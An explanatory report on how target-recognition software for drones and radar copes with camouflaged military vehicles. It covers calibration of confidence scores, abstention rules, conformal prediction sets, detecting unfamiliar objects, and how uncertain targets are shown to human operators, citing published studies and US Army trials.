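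Shaya then trained a network on two simple scenes and tested it on three cluttered ones. Accuracy was 96.8 percent on new images from the training scenes but only 22.8 percent in the new scenes. When the network was shown only the area around the vehicle, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 percent, so the wider background had been misleading it. But removing that background recovered only 8 of the 74 percentage points lost. The ground near the vehicle may explain some of the remaining loss. Shaya kept an area 80 pixels square, and a typical vehicle's box was 45 pixels square, so about two-thirds of the area was not vehicle. The study does not isolate the other causes.

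A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background slightly more, although the pretraining might have been expected to make it focus on the vehicle. Its accuracy in the new scenes was 16.8 percent. These results show that accuracy can depend heavily on whether the test scenes are new, but the Fuzhou score might not fall as far in a new place, because the sensors and targets are different.

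The radar's downward viewing angle also changes the image, because it alters the length of the shadow and which surfaces reflect most strongly. Shaya trained networks at some angles and tested them at others, always with the same number of images. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. Shaya did not test whether more images at every angle would.

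In another experiment, Shaya trained the network on images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but showed it the other ten only at an angle 45 degrees away. The network correctly named those ten 9.0 percent of the time. Accuracy on the same task was 22.4 percent when it had seen none of the 40 types at the test angle, so adding images of the 30 made the results for the other ten worse. In 89.5 percent of cases, the network misidentified one of the ten as one of the 30. According to Shaya, it had learned to associate the look of the angle itself with those 30 types.

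The same could happen with covers. If a developer has pictures of netted trucks but no netted tanks, a network may learn to associate nets with trucks, and retraining could make it worse at naming a netted tank. Stein and colleagues avoided this imbalance by adding artificial camouflage to all 15 of their vehicle types, but a developer who relied on available real photographs might not.

Shaya describes the wrong labels as confident, although the paper only counts labels and does not report confidence scores. The paper proposes a simple safeguard for radar, which is to pass an image to an analyst whenever the nearest stored example of a candidate vehicle was taken from a very different angle. An aircraft's instruments record the angle of every image, but software would have to estimate how much of a tank a net has hidden from the image itself.

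## How can a recogniser tell that it is unsure?

In most systems, the only sign of doubt about a covered vehicle is the confidence score the network gives its label. The score looks like a probability, but it can be far higher than the chance that the label is right.

### Where the score comes from

A classifier calculates a raw score, which can be any number, for each class on its list. A formula called softmax then turns these scores into shares that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose the scores are 4 for a tank, 2 for a howitzer and 1 for a truck. The powers are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the tank's share is 54.6 out of 64.7, or 0.84.

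If the raw scores were twice as large, the tank's share would be 0.98 instead of 0.84. The label and the network's accuracy would stay the same, so accuracy alone cannot show which share is the better estimate. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) notes that such shares obey the basic rules of probability but are not guaranteed to be calibrated. In its example, an image classifier's shares were too close to 0 and 1.

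Softmax also discards the overall level of the raw scores, which would help with an unfamiliar vehicle. If all three raw scores fall by 3, to 1, −1 and −2, the tank's share is still 0.84, because only the differences between them matter. A howitzer under hay may give the network weak evidence for every class, yet the top label can have the same confidence as for a bare tank in good light. Many YOLO detectors avoid this loss by scoring each class separately, but their training does not guarantee calibrated scores either.

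### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, engineers group a detector's reports by confidence score and compare each group's average score with the share of its reports that are correct. The counts below are invented.

| Scores | Reports | Average score | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

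The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the reports. Here it is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.08. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) also describes an unweighted version for detectors, which would give 0.067.

A recogniser can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for one group of reports. Suppose 100 reports have an average score of 0.9 and 90 of them are right, which is perfect calibration. If 78 of the 80 reports on bare vehicles are right, then only 12 of the 20 on covered vehicles are, or 60 percent. Some evaluators look for such groups by sorting boxes by size and position as well as score. The same review reports that detectors are generally worse calibrated near the edges of an image than in the middle. An army could sort reports by type of cover in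 the same way, but published figures of that kind are hard to find.

The nearest evidence comes from research on self-driving cars in bad weather. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) measured the calibration error of several detectors and found that it never exceeded 0.03 for the YOLO models, in clear or bad weather. Transformer-based detectors and two-stage detectors, which propose regions and then classify them, had larger calibration errors outside their training conditions. So confidence scores can stay reliable in an unfamiliar scene, depending on the detector.

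A detector with an error of 0.03 can still be overconfident in its high-scoring boxes, because the error depends on which boxes the evaluator counts. Suppose a detector outputs 1,000 boxes. If 900 have scores near zero and are almost all wrong, they add almost nothing to the error. The other 100 could have scores of 0.9 and be right only 65 percent of the time, and the total error would still be about 0.025. Kuzucu and colleagues, cited in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026), therefore measure calibration only on the boxes that a system would report.

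Developers can often repair the scores afterwards. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one constant, which would undo the doubling in the example above. Developers choose the constant using labelled images, which have to resemble the ones the system will process. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in unfamiliar conditions, warns that calibration often breaks when conditions change and is hard to restore without labels from the new conditions. Scores can become too high for some classes or object sizes and too low for others. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared several repair methods on the MSTAR radar images of military vehicles, and two established ones improved the scores little or made them worse.

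### The US Air Force case

The best-known military example of misplaced confidence is a test that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021, when he was a senior intelligence official in the US Air Force. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental target recognition program first received data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right about 25 percent of the time. He was more worried that "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", and he blamed the training data.

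At least three things changed at once: the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles. The angle alone could have caused a drop of this size, since Shaya's radar classifiers did about as badly at an unfamiliar angle. But no public evidence shows that the angle was the cause in Simpson's test, and the report mentions no camouflage.

It also does not give the type of sensor, the kind of network, the number of images or the definition of a right answer. The 90 percent figure is ambiguous too. If it was the program's average confidence score, confidence exceeded accuracy by 65 percentage points. But it could be the accuracy the developers expected from earlier tests, which would not measure calibration.

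Retellings have made the case less clear. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* changed the missile to a surface-to-air missile and called the 90 percent a "confidence interval", which is a different statistical idea. Air Force Times later wrote that the program scored 25 percent "in real conditions", although Defense One describes only a test. The case is probably genuine, because an Air Force general had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure, but outsiders cannot check the numbers.

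### When to ask a person

Abstention means the software gives no label and passes the case to a person. The standard rule for when to abstain comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces later work on abstention to his 1970 paper.

Suppose that a wrong label costs 100 units and asking a person costs 5. If the label has a probability p of being right, the expected cost of using it is 100 × (1 − p). The software should use the label when this is less than the cost of asking:

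100 × (1 − p) < 5, so p > 0.95

In general, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the penalty for asking to the penalty for a wrong label. If the penalties were 5 units for asking and 1,000 for a wrong label, the threshold would rise to 0.995.

The calculation needs the true probability, but the software has only a score. If scores are calibrated, accepting a label at 0.96 has an expected loss of 4, which is 1 unit less than asking a person. If labels with that score are right only 60 percent of the time, as in the invented group of covered vehicles above, the expected loss is 40. Compared with asking, the rule therefore saves 1 unit on each familiar vehicle but adds 35 on each covered one. Once covered vehicles account for more than about 3 percent of the labels at 0.96, asking a person every time would give a lower expected loss.

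A higher threshold helps only if correct labels still tend to score higher than wrong ones. If labels for covered vehicles with a score of 0.99 are right 70 percent of the time, each has an expected penalty of 30. To find a threshold that works, a developer would have to check the scores against labelled images of covered vehicles, which are in short supply.

The cost of 5 also assumes that the person gives the right answer. If the person is wrong in 10 percent of the referred cases, asking costs 15 on average and the threshold drops to 0.85.

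Taylor and colleagues use the same reasoning to decide which boxes a detector should keep. Let λ be the number of false alarms that a user would accept to avoid one miss, and p the probability that a box contains a real object. Measured in false alarms, the expected loss is λp from discarding the box and 1 − p from keeping it. The software should therefore keep the box when p is at least 1/(1 + λ). A user who would accept 19 false alarms to avoid one miss should keep any box with at least a 5 percent chance of being real. The rule again depends on an accurate p, which Taylor and colleagues estimate with a separate model trained on 21,831 labelled street images, so it has the same weakness if the streets differ from those in the images.

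### Recognising that a vehicle is unfamiliar

A developer can add a check on whether the object resembles the training images at all, which engineers call out-of-distribution detection. One common version uses the raw scores, because softmax discards their overall level. In the earlier example, raising e to each raw score and adding the results gives 64.7 for scores of 4, 2 and 1, and 3.2 for scores of 1, −1 and −2, although the winning share is 0.84 in both cases. A low total suggests that the object doesn't fit any known class well. Another version stores the network's internal measurements of the training images and calculates how far a new object's measurements are from the nearest stored ones. In both versions, the developer sets a threshold that most familiar objects pass, and the software refers the rest to a person.

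*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that researchers use "out of distribution" in two senses. Some mean only an object of a new class, such as a tank shown to a network that has learned only cars. Others also include a known class whose appearance has changed, such as a T-90 under branches. Camouflage covers mostly produce this second case. According to *Know When to Abstain* (2025), most research on abstention in changed conditions has concentrated on new classes and neglected changed appearance.

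These methods assume that an unfamiliar object produces unusual measurements, and that unusual measurements go with errors. A cover can make both assumptions false. A netted T-90 may produce much the same measurements as an ordinary Leopard 2, so the check passes a wrong label. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) attributes this problem to overlapping classes rather than to a particular measure of uncertainty. A wrap may also produce unusual measurements without preventing a correct label, so the check refers vehicles for review unnecessarily.

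A recogniser may also fail to notice that a vehicle is unfamiliar when the surroundings are familiar, if its measurements describe the ground as much as the vehicle. Shaya cites an experiment on MSTAR in which removing the ground around the vehicles lowered a trained classifier's accuracy from 98 to 33 percent, almost as much as removing the vehicles did.

In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) tested how well such checks work on detectors. They trained three families of detector on everyday objects or street scenes and showed them images that contained only objects from other classes. When the new classes resembled the old ones, as a fox resembles a dog, the checks picked out about 14 percent of the unknown objects. For the least similar classes, the figure was between 3 and 9 percent, depending on the method. The detectors ignored most of the rest. Similar objects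 were easier to find but also more likely to be labelled as a known class. A covered tank still has much in common with a bare one, so the results for similar classes probably apply better to it, though Montoya and colleagues did not test objects with a changed appearance.

Some developers build the check into the recogniser. *Unified Calibration-Based Failure Prediction Quantization for Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes a method that generates artificial classes during training, so that the network also trains on stand-ins for objects outside its list. The method then gives each new target a score for how identifiable it is. It did better than other methods on two established datasets, but those comparisons are weak evidence of how it would perform on a tank under a net.

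### Sets of possible labels

Software can also answer with several labels when one is too uncertain. Conformal prediction is a way of building such sets with a guarantee about how often they contain the right label. It works with any classifier, and the usual version has four steps:

1. The developer sets aside labelled images that played no part in training, say 99 of them.
2. For each one, the software calculates 1 minus the score it gave to the true label. A large value means that the classifier did badly.
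3. It sorts the 99 values. For a guarantee of 90 percent, it takes the 90th smallest as a cut-off.
4. For each new image, it lists every label for which 1 minus the score is no larger than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.8, any label with a score of at least 0.2 goes on the list. A vehicle with scores of 0.55 for T-90, 0.30 for Leopard 2 and 0.10 for M1A2 would get the answer "T-90 or Leopard 2".

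The guarantee does not need calibrated scores. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99, its value is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of falling among the first 90, and in those cases the true label is on the list. The guarantee also holds for a poor classifier, but the lists are longer. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) notes that a guarantee of 100 percent would require a list of every possible label, which is useless.

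The argument depends on the new image being interchangeable with the 99 old ones, which statisticians call exchangeability. If the developer used only bare vehicles in step 1, a vehicle under branches comes from a different source, and its place in the order is no longer random but likely to be near the bad end. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found the same problem with medical images, where the sets contained the right label as often as promised on familiar images but not on images from new conditions. Repeating the procedure with 1,000 images from the new conditions restored the guarantee for those conditions.

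Mixing some covered vehicles into the calibration images does not fully solve the problem, because the guarantee is an average over all vehicles. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it may not hold for a particular subgroup. If 10 percent of vehicles are covered, the sets could include the right label for 95 percent of bare vehicles but only 45 percent of covered ones and still reach 90 percent overall. An army could calibrate separately for each kind of cover, but it would need labelled images of each kind and a way to tell which kind is in each new image.

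Detectors can also miss objects, and a list of labels gives no information about those. Taylor and colleagues' survey found that many guarantees for detectors cover only the objects already found. To cover missed objects too, a method has to calibrate the confidence threshold itself, as *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) does. In one test on everyday photographs, the method's miss rate was 1.9 percent, against a permitted 2 percent, and it kept an average of 11.7 boxes per image.

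Taylor and colleagues applied that step to a YOLO detector in bad weather, with a permitted miss rate of 20 percent. With a single threshold for all weathers, the detector missed about 25 percent of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the miss rate at 19 percent, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. At night, the detector missed 28 to 36 percent of objects with thresholds set on clear days. Separate thresholds brought the miss rate back within 20 percent, but produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image.

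A guarantee against misses can also produce more false alarms when the objects are ambiguous. Taylor and colleagues cite a study that applied the same technique to lung scans, with a permitted miss rate of 10 percent. The detector gave about 2 false alarms per scan on nodules that at least three readers had marked, and 118 on the set with the least agreement between readers. Camouflage is meant to make vehicles ambiguous, so a guarantee against missing them could produce a similar increase in false alarms.

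### From "T-90" to "tank" to "vehicle"

A recogniser that cannot identify a vehicle's exact type may still recognise its general class. Developers can arrange the labels as a tree, with T-90, Leopard 2 and M1A2 under "tank", and tanks and howitzers under "tracked armoured vehicle". The software adds the scores on each branch and reports the most specific label that passes the threshold. For example, an image might score 0.50 for T-90, 0.30 for Leopard 2, 0.12 for M1A2 and 0.05 for a howitzer, the PzH 2000. No single type reaches a threshold of 0.9, so the software would report "tank", which has 0.92. At a threshold of 0.95, it would report "tracked armoured vehicle", which has 0.97.

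A coarser label, such as "tank" instead of a specific model, suits vehicles photographed from nearby, which usually stay easy to see under a cover but become hard to identify. The results of Stein and colleagues do not show how often their detector confused one type of tank with another, or how often it confused a tank with a howitzer. The label "tank" would fix the first kind of error but not the second.

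People who label images sometimes do the same. In *LEVIRDet* (2026), a collection of aerial and satellite images with 159 categories, each object has the most specific label that the image supports, or a broader one when the details are too blurred. Training on such labels gives a network practice in answering "vehicle" when a person could not be more specific.

Coarser labels also work with conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity* (Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2025) describes one method that always answers with a single branch of the tree and another that can combine a few branches. If the plausible labels are T-90 and PzH 2000, the first method would have to answer "tracked armoured vehicle", which also includes every other tank and howitzer. The second could answer "T-90 or PzH 2000". Its sets are smaller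 but harder to compute.

A broad label is easier to get right because it covers more objects. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) observes that software could reach 100 percent accuracy by giving every object the label at the top of the label hierarchy. "Vehicle" is correct for both a tank and a school bus, so an operator who needs to tell them apart learns only where the vehicle is.

The method depends on the network's mistakes staying within the right branch, but an unfamiliar cover can push them into another. If a network classifies a howitzer under hay as a farm cart, adding up the scores for howitzers and tanks doesn't help, because most of the total score is in the civilian branch. If the individual scores are overconfident, their sums will be too. A broader label also doesn't help with an inflatable decoy, because "T-90", "tank" and "vehicle" are all wrong.

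Coarser labels also do not help when the detector misses a vehicle. The off-the-shelf detectors that Liezenga and colleagues tested scored poorly even though they did not have to distinguish between kinds of vehicle.

### Vehicles that produce no box

All the methods described so far, apart from calibrating the detection threshold, work only once the detector has drawn a box. The software can give the box a low score, compare it with training images, list several labels for it or give it a broader label. If the detector mistakes a covered tank for part of a hedge and draws no box, the software has nothing to refer to a person, and the operator sees an empty field with no warning.

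Research on detector errors also leaves out missed objects. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) estimates the probability that each box is wrong, but a missed object has no box and therefore no internal measurements to work from. In one of the image sets that Montoya and colleagues examined, up to 59 percent of the images produced no box above the threshold. Earlier studies had tested their out-of-distribution checks only on images that did produce one, so those studies could not count the missed objects as failures.

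An ordinary detector also gives no score for how confident it is that a region is empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tried to derive one from the confidence scores of two detectors. For regions of one fixed size, the calibration error was 0.99, where 1 is the worst possible. Recalibration lowered it to 0.002, but for regions of other sizes the error returned to about its original level.

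Lowering the threshold is the simplest way to reduce silent misses, but it can produce many more false alarms. A detector typically calculates a large, fixed number of boxes and discards most of them, so a tank with no reported box may well have a box with a score of 0.1. Taylor and colleagues' night-time results include a rate of 117 false alarms per image. At that rate, a camera taking one image a second would produce about 7,000 a minute, far more than an operator could check. Some objects also have no matching box at any score, so lowering the threshold cannot recover them.

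### Looking for objects without naming them

Ordinary training teaches a detector to treat anything outside its list of classes as background. Class-free detection trains it to mark anything that looks like a separate object, even if it can't name the object. A tank in a metal shed might then at least appear as an "unknown object". Recent results on aerial images show large gains, from a low base, in the share of unlisted objects that such detectors find.

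On DIOR, a collection of aerial images, the method in *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) raised the share of unknown objects found from 2.8 to 19.9 percent, which still leaves about four in five unfound. It also reduced the number of unknown objects mislabelled as a known class from 1,833 to 1,143. On a smaller aerial collection, the method in *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* (2026) found 19 to 24 percentage points more of the unknown objects than the best competing methods, and hardly ever mislabelled them as a known class. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) reports a best result of 39.2 percent on everyday photographs in which people had labelled both the known and the unknown objects.

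None of these tests used objects that somebody had tried to hide. A ship or bridge missing from a detector's list of known classes usually has clear edges, but a vehicle under netting may not. A detector that marks every separate object will also mark haystacks, wrecks and sheds. Loukovitis, Karampinis and Voulodimos (2025), in *Fast Post-Hoc Confidence Fusion for 3-Class Open-Set Aerial Object Detection*, criticise methods that rely on a single uncertainty score because they often confuse unknown objects with background clutter. Their own system, which detects other aircraft from a drone, combines several scores to separate the two.

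### Judging the whole image

A monitor can warn about an image without finding the missed object. Developers train it on images in which they know what the detector missed, so that it learns what those images have in common. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built one for a YOLO detector that looks for people. It compares the detector's internal measurements with those of a large general-purpose vision model and rejects the image when the two differ too much. The team set the threshold so that the monitor would wrongly reject about 5 percent of the images in which the detector had found everyone.

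The detector found 64.3 percent of the people in familiar photographs, and 84.5 percent in the images that the monitor accepted. Standard out-of-distribution checks on the detector raised the detection rate only to about 65 percent, because the detector missed many people in ordinary pictures. The monitor improves the rate by rejecting difficult images, which a person or another system must then handle.

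The monitor helped less on unfamiliar images. In cartoons, sketches, paintings and three other kinds of picture, the detector found 29.1 percent of the people on average, and 34.2 percent in the images the monitor accepted. In rain, snow and fog, the monitor raised the figure from 66.1 to 71.4 percent. The paper's conclusion reports about 85 percent on both familiar and unfamiliar images, which its results contradict. A monitor trained on missed bare tanks could likewise be less useful for detecting missed covered ones. Such a monitor also gives no location, so an operator would have to search the whole picture, and it requires a second large network to run alongside the detector.

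### Comparing with earlier images

When a drone has photographed the same place before, software can align the old image with the new one, correct for changes in light and mark whatever else has changed. This method does not depend on what a covered vehicle looks like, so a new kind of net is no harder for it than an old one. A clump of bushes that was not there yesterday deserves attention even if it looks exactly like real bushes. The comparison may also show fresh tracks leading into a strip of trees, the clue that Kuzyakin's drone operator followed.

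To find vehicles by comparing images for changes, an army needs a recent image of the same place from a similar angle, which rules out most first visits and many flights by small attack drones. The images must also be aligned precisely. If a tank covers 4 by 8 pixels, an error of 4 pixels makes the edge of every roof and hedge appear as a change as wide as the tank. Many real changes have nothing to do with hidden vehicles, because shadows move during the day, farmers cut hay, shells leave craters and civilian cars come and go. A tank that was already under its net when the drone took the first picture produces no change.

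## How is an uncertain target shown to an operator?

When a detector gives a covered tank a low confidence score, the software can discard the detection or pass it to an operator. If it passes it on, the display has to show the operator where to look without implying that the software has identified the object.

Suppose a T-90 stands under cut branches at the edge of a wood. A drone's detector draws a box around it, but the confidence score is below the software's usual threshold for reporting a target.

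### Showing and naming

The software should need less evidence to show an object than to name it. An unnecessary mark on the screen wastes a glance, but a wrong name can do much more harm, because the operator may see the object as a tank from then on and pass that name to other units. With the invented figures used earlier, a box is worth showing if it has at least a 5 percent chance of containing a real object, but a label needs at least a 95 percent chance of being right. Between those levels, the display can mark the place and call it an "unidentified object".

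A single score does not work well both for deciding whether to show an object and for choosing its label. Suppose a detector gives a 0.9 chance that an object is a vehicle and, if it is, a 0.4 chance that it is a T-90, 0.3 that it is a Leopard 2 and 0.2 that it is an M1A2. Some detectors, including several versions of YOLO, multiply the two kinds of score, which gives the best label 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. With a single threshold of 0.5, the software would discard an object that it rates as 90 percent likely to be a vehicle, only because no single tank label scores high enough. A separate threshold for display would keep the object on the screen. The multiplied scores for the three tanks add up to 0.81, which might justify the label "possible tank".

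The thresholds for showing and naming a vehicle both depend on calibrated scores, and a camouflage cover can upset the calibration. If the scores for covered vehicles are too high, the display may print wrong names even with a strict naming threshold. A lenient threshold for showing vehicles still keeps many of them in view when their scores are too low.

### What a lower threshold costs

Showing weak detections wastes more of the operator's time when more ordinary objects look slightly like tanks. In this invented example, a detector considers 1,000 objects in a drone's video, of which 20 are covered tanks and the rest are bushes, sheds, wrecks and civilian vehicles. The operator needs 20 seconds to check each detection shown.

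| Threshold for showing | Tanks found | False alarms | Cues | Time to check | Share of cues that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 | 5 | 11 | under 4 minutes | about 1 in 2 |
| Loose | 16 | 98 | 114 | 38 minutes | 1 in 7 |

The loose threshold finds ten more tanks but takes about 34 minutes longer, or nearly three and a half minutes for each extra tank. Four tanks stay hidden at either threshold. An analyst mapping a quiet sector could spare the extra time, but a crew looking for a tank that is about to fire could not.

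Showing the highest-scoring cues first helps the operator find tanks sooner. The first 11 cues contain six tanks, which the operator finds in less than four minutes. The other 103 cues contain ten tanks, about one in ten, and the operator can check them as time allows. If those ten tanks were spread evenly through the remaining cues, an operator who checked 30 cues in ten minutes would find about eight tanks in total. The drawback is that the best-hidden vehicles tend to come last.

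Published performance figures often leave out false alarms, which largely determine the operator's workload. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Smart weapons* that its Avengers Labs platform detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment in video from DELTA, the Ukrainian army's battlefield information system, and takes 2.2 seconds per detection. It does not say how many false alarms the platform raises or how many of the vehicles were under cover. Yuriy Myronenko, Ukraine's deputy defence minister, says in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month. If every stream produced ten false alarms and each alarm took 20 seconds to dismiss, the checking would take about 2,800 hours a month, or the full-time work of about 17 people.

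### What the operator needs to see

Once the software has marked the T-90's position, a good picture of the tank is the most useful thing it can add. Detectors often work on a reduced copy of each frame, and enlarging that copy adds no detail, so the display should take its enlargement from the original frame. The operator may then see a track or a barrel that was not visible in the reduced copy.

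A close crop also removes the surroundings, which may contain the best evidence. Kuzyakin's operator found a tank by following the marks its tracks had left, which would lie outside a close crop. Operators therefore also need a wider view and the target's position on a map that shows the road, the tree line and anything earlier flights found nearby.

The operator should next see the possible labels. "T-90 or Leopard 2" gives them something to check, such as the number of wheels, whereas "T-90, 0.55" alone encourages them to agree. The list should also let the operator choose an answer the network cannot give. The network may list only tanks for a howitzer under branches, and an operator who has to pick from that list will choose wrongly however carefully they look.

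Showing the operator why the software is uncertain can help them decide what to do. If the target covers too few pixels, a closer view or a longer lens should help. If it is large and sharp but unlike the training images, a closer view may not help the software much, though a person might recognise the vehicle at once. If a thermal camera and an ordinary one give conflicting results, the operator can look at both pictures. Software can identify these problems from the size of the box around the target, the target's similarity to the closest training images and the separate outputs of the sensors. The software cannot reliably report that branches are hiding the turret unless developers have trained it to find turrets and branches.

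### Experiments on displaying uncertainty

Displays usually show uncertainty as a confidence score. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) suggests that a score for each case is better than a general statement of reliability. In a flight simulator, two groups of 15 instructor pilots each used a neural-network aid that advised them how to handle ice on the aircraft, and every pilot flew 28 approaches. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other group also saw its current confidence. Pilots in that group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

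Those pilots could feel within seconds whether the advice was working. But a drone operator who mistakes a tank for a bush may never find out, so scores may help less in that job.

Confidence scores also do little to improve accuracy if the operator has no knowledge that the model lacks. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict from census data whether someone had a high income. Participants who saw the model's confidence relied on it more when it was high and less when it was low. Their decisions were no more accurate, probably because they had little knowledge to add when the model was unsure. An operator who has flown over the same wood for months does have relevant knowledge, which is some reason to expect a better result.

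A single number also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. If developers have checked 20 labels on covered vehicles and found 12 right, the estimate is 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 40 to 80 percent. If they have checked 2,000 and found 1,200 right, the range is about 58 to 62 percent. If the display shows "0.60" in both cases, the operator can't tell the rough estimate from the precise one. Unusual covers have few test images, so the range for them will usually be wide.

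There is better evidence for showing alternative labels. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports a large online experiment in which people labelled images with the help of one suggested label, a list of fixed length or a conformal set, which is a list whose length varies with the model's uncertainty. The conformal sets were no better than the simpler displays on easy images, and sometimes worse. They helped most on images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were short. Images of covered vehicles are unlike the training data, but they may also produce long sets. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists that contained the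 right answer equally often. The varying length may help because people can also use it to judge how hard the case is.

It is less clear whether the operator should be free to answer outside the list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2024), a study with 2,751 participants, found that people did better when they had to choose from the list than when they could overrule it. That result depends on the list usually containing the right answer. A camouflage cover that the developers never tested can make the list omit the right answer more often, with no warning on the screen, so the case for an "other" button is stronger here than in that study.

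Showing a stored image of a T-90 next to the object in the wood may reassure operators more than it informs them. *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) tested example images in an online drawing game, after the software had failed to recognise a player's sketch. Players who saw typical drawings of the thing they had meant to draw felt that they understood the software better and rated it as more capable, although it had just failed. Showing similar drawings of other things did not always improve people's opinion of the software. The study measured opinions, not whether people made correct decisions. To check whether a hidden object is a T-90, an operator would probably be better served by a picture of the most similar alternative, such as a Leopard 2 or even a haystack.

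None of these experiments involved hidden vehicles or hours of watching video, so an army can use them to decide what to test but would still need to run its own tests.

### A second look

If the T-90 is still only a shape under branches, another sensor may help the operator identify it more than any change to the display. In the example, one in seven of the 114 cues is a tank. Suppose a thermal camera shows a warm patch at 80 percent of the covered tanks and 20 percent of the false alarms. About 13 tanks and 20 false alarms would then look warm, so a warm cue would have about a 40 percent chance of being a tank, compared with 14 percent for all cues.

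Suppose the drone then flies lower over the warm objects. Suppose also that the operator sees running gear or a gun on 80 percent of the tanks and thinks they see one or the other on 5 percent of the other objects. A cue that passes both checks has about a 91 percent chance of being a tank, and the drone makes about 32 close approaches instead of 114.

A cold reading does not rule out a tank. Three of the 16 tanks would look cold, perhaps because their engines have been off all night or heat-masking wraps cover them. They would be among about 82 cold cues, so each cold cue has about a 4 percent chance of being a tank. An operator who deletes every cold cue loses those three tanks and the benefit of lowering the threshold to catch them.

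The calculation assumes that the two checks fail for different reasons, but a burning wreck is warm and has tracks, so it passes both. Repeated frames from the same position are even weaker evidence. If the detector mistakes branches for a vehicle in one frame, it will usually do so in the next ten, and a display that raises the confidence with every frame will make one weak detection look strong.

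Flying closer also takes time and can expose the drone. Better lenses are an alternative, since doubling the magnification doubles the number of pixels across the target at the same distance. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research enables Soldiers to 'see' farther through advanced UAS optics* describes a compact folded telescope for drones that engineers at Fort Belvoir were working on in January 2026. One of them, Brian Kellermeyer, says that when combined with AiTR software for "rapid search and cueing", it gives much sharper images at long range than current equipment. The article gives no measurements. A longer lens narrows the view, so it suits a second look better than the first search.

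### Confirm, reject or leave open

After looking again, the operator may be sure that the object is a vehicle but not that it is a T-90. A single "confirm" button would merge these two judgements and could also merge them with a decision to attack. A display can keep them separate by letting the operator confirm "armoured vehicle, type unknown" without approving anything else.

Operators also need a way to leave a case open. If the only choices are yes and no, they will reject objects that they merely failed to recognise. The system should store each open case with its picture, place and time, so that the next crew can look again. The option also matters for retraining, because developers who treat every rejected box as a false alarm will train the next model to classify well-hidden tanks as background.

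### The US Army's trials

American tests divide the work much as in the arrangement described here. Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, reports on an exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in which a small drone launched itself, searched an area and sent the targets it detected to a map application that soldiers already carry on a phone-like device. Sergeant Brian Ward, a squad leader who took part, called it a "game changer" and wanted the drone to detect as many targets as possible, especially if a soldier could choose which to nominate for attack. In effect, he was asking for a low threshold for showing objects, with a human decision afterwards. He did not say how many false alarms he would accept.

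The programme's lead, Mathew Wilson, said at the time that the Army had not yet fielded AiTR. He presumably meant on small drones, because the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center modernizes Army's countermine mission at Sandhills Project* says the same research centre fielded an earlier form of it in Iraq and Afghanistan.

According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the centre tested the software with an operational unit in 2026 and changed it in response to soldiers' comments. The centre trains its models on images from many environments so that they can find hidden or camouflaged targets in poor conditions. It also planned a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with software that coordinates several drones. More drones would give the same soldiers more cues, so the false alarm rate would matter more than with one drone. ExecutiveGov does not report detection rates, how the soldiers'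 display shows uncertainty, or what changes the soldiers requested.

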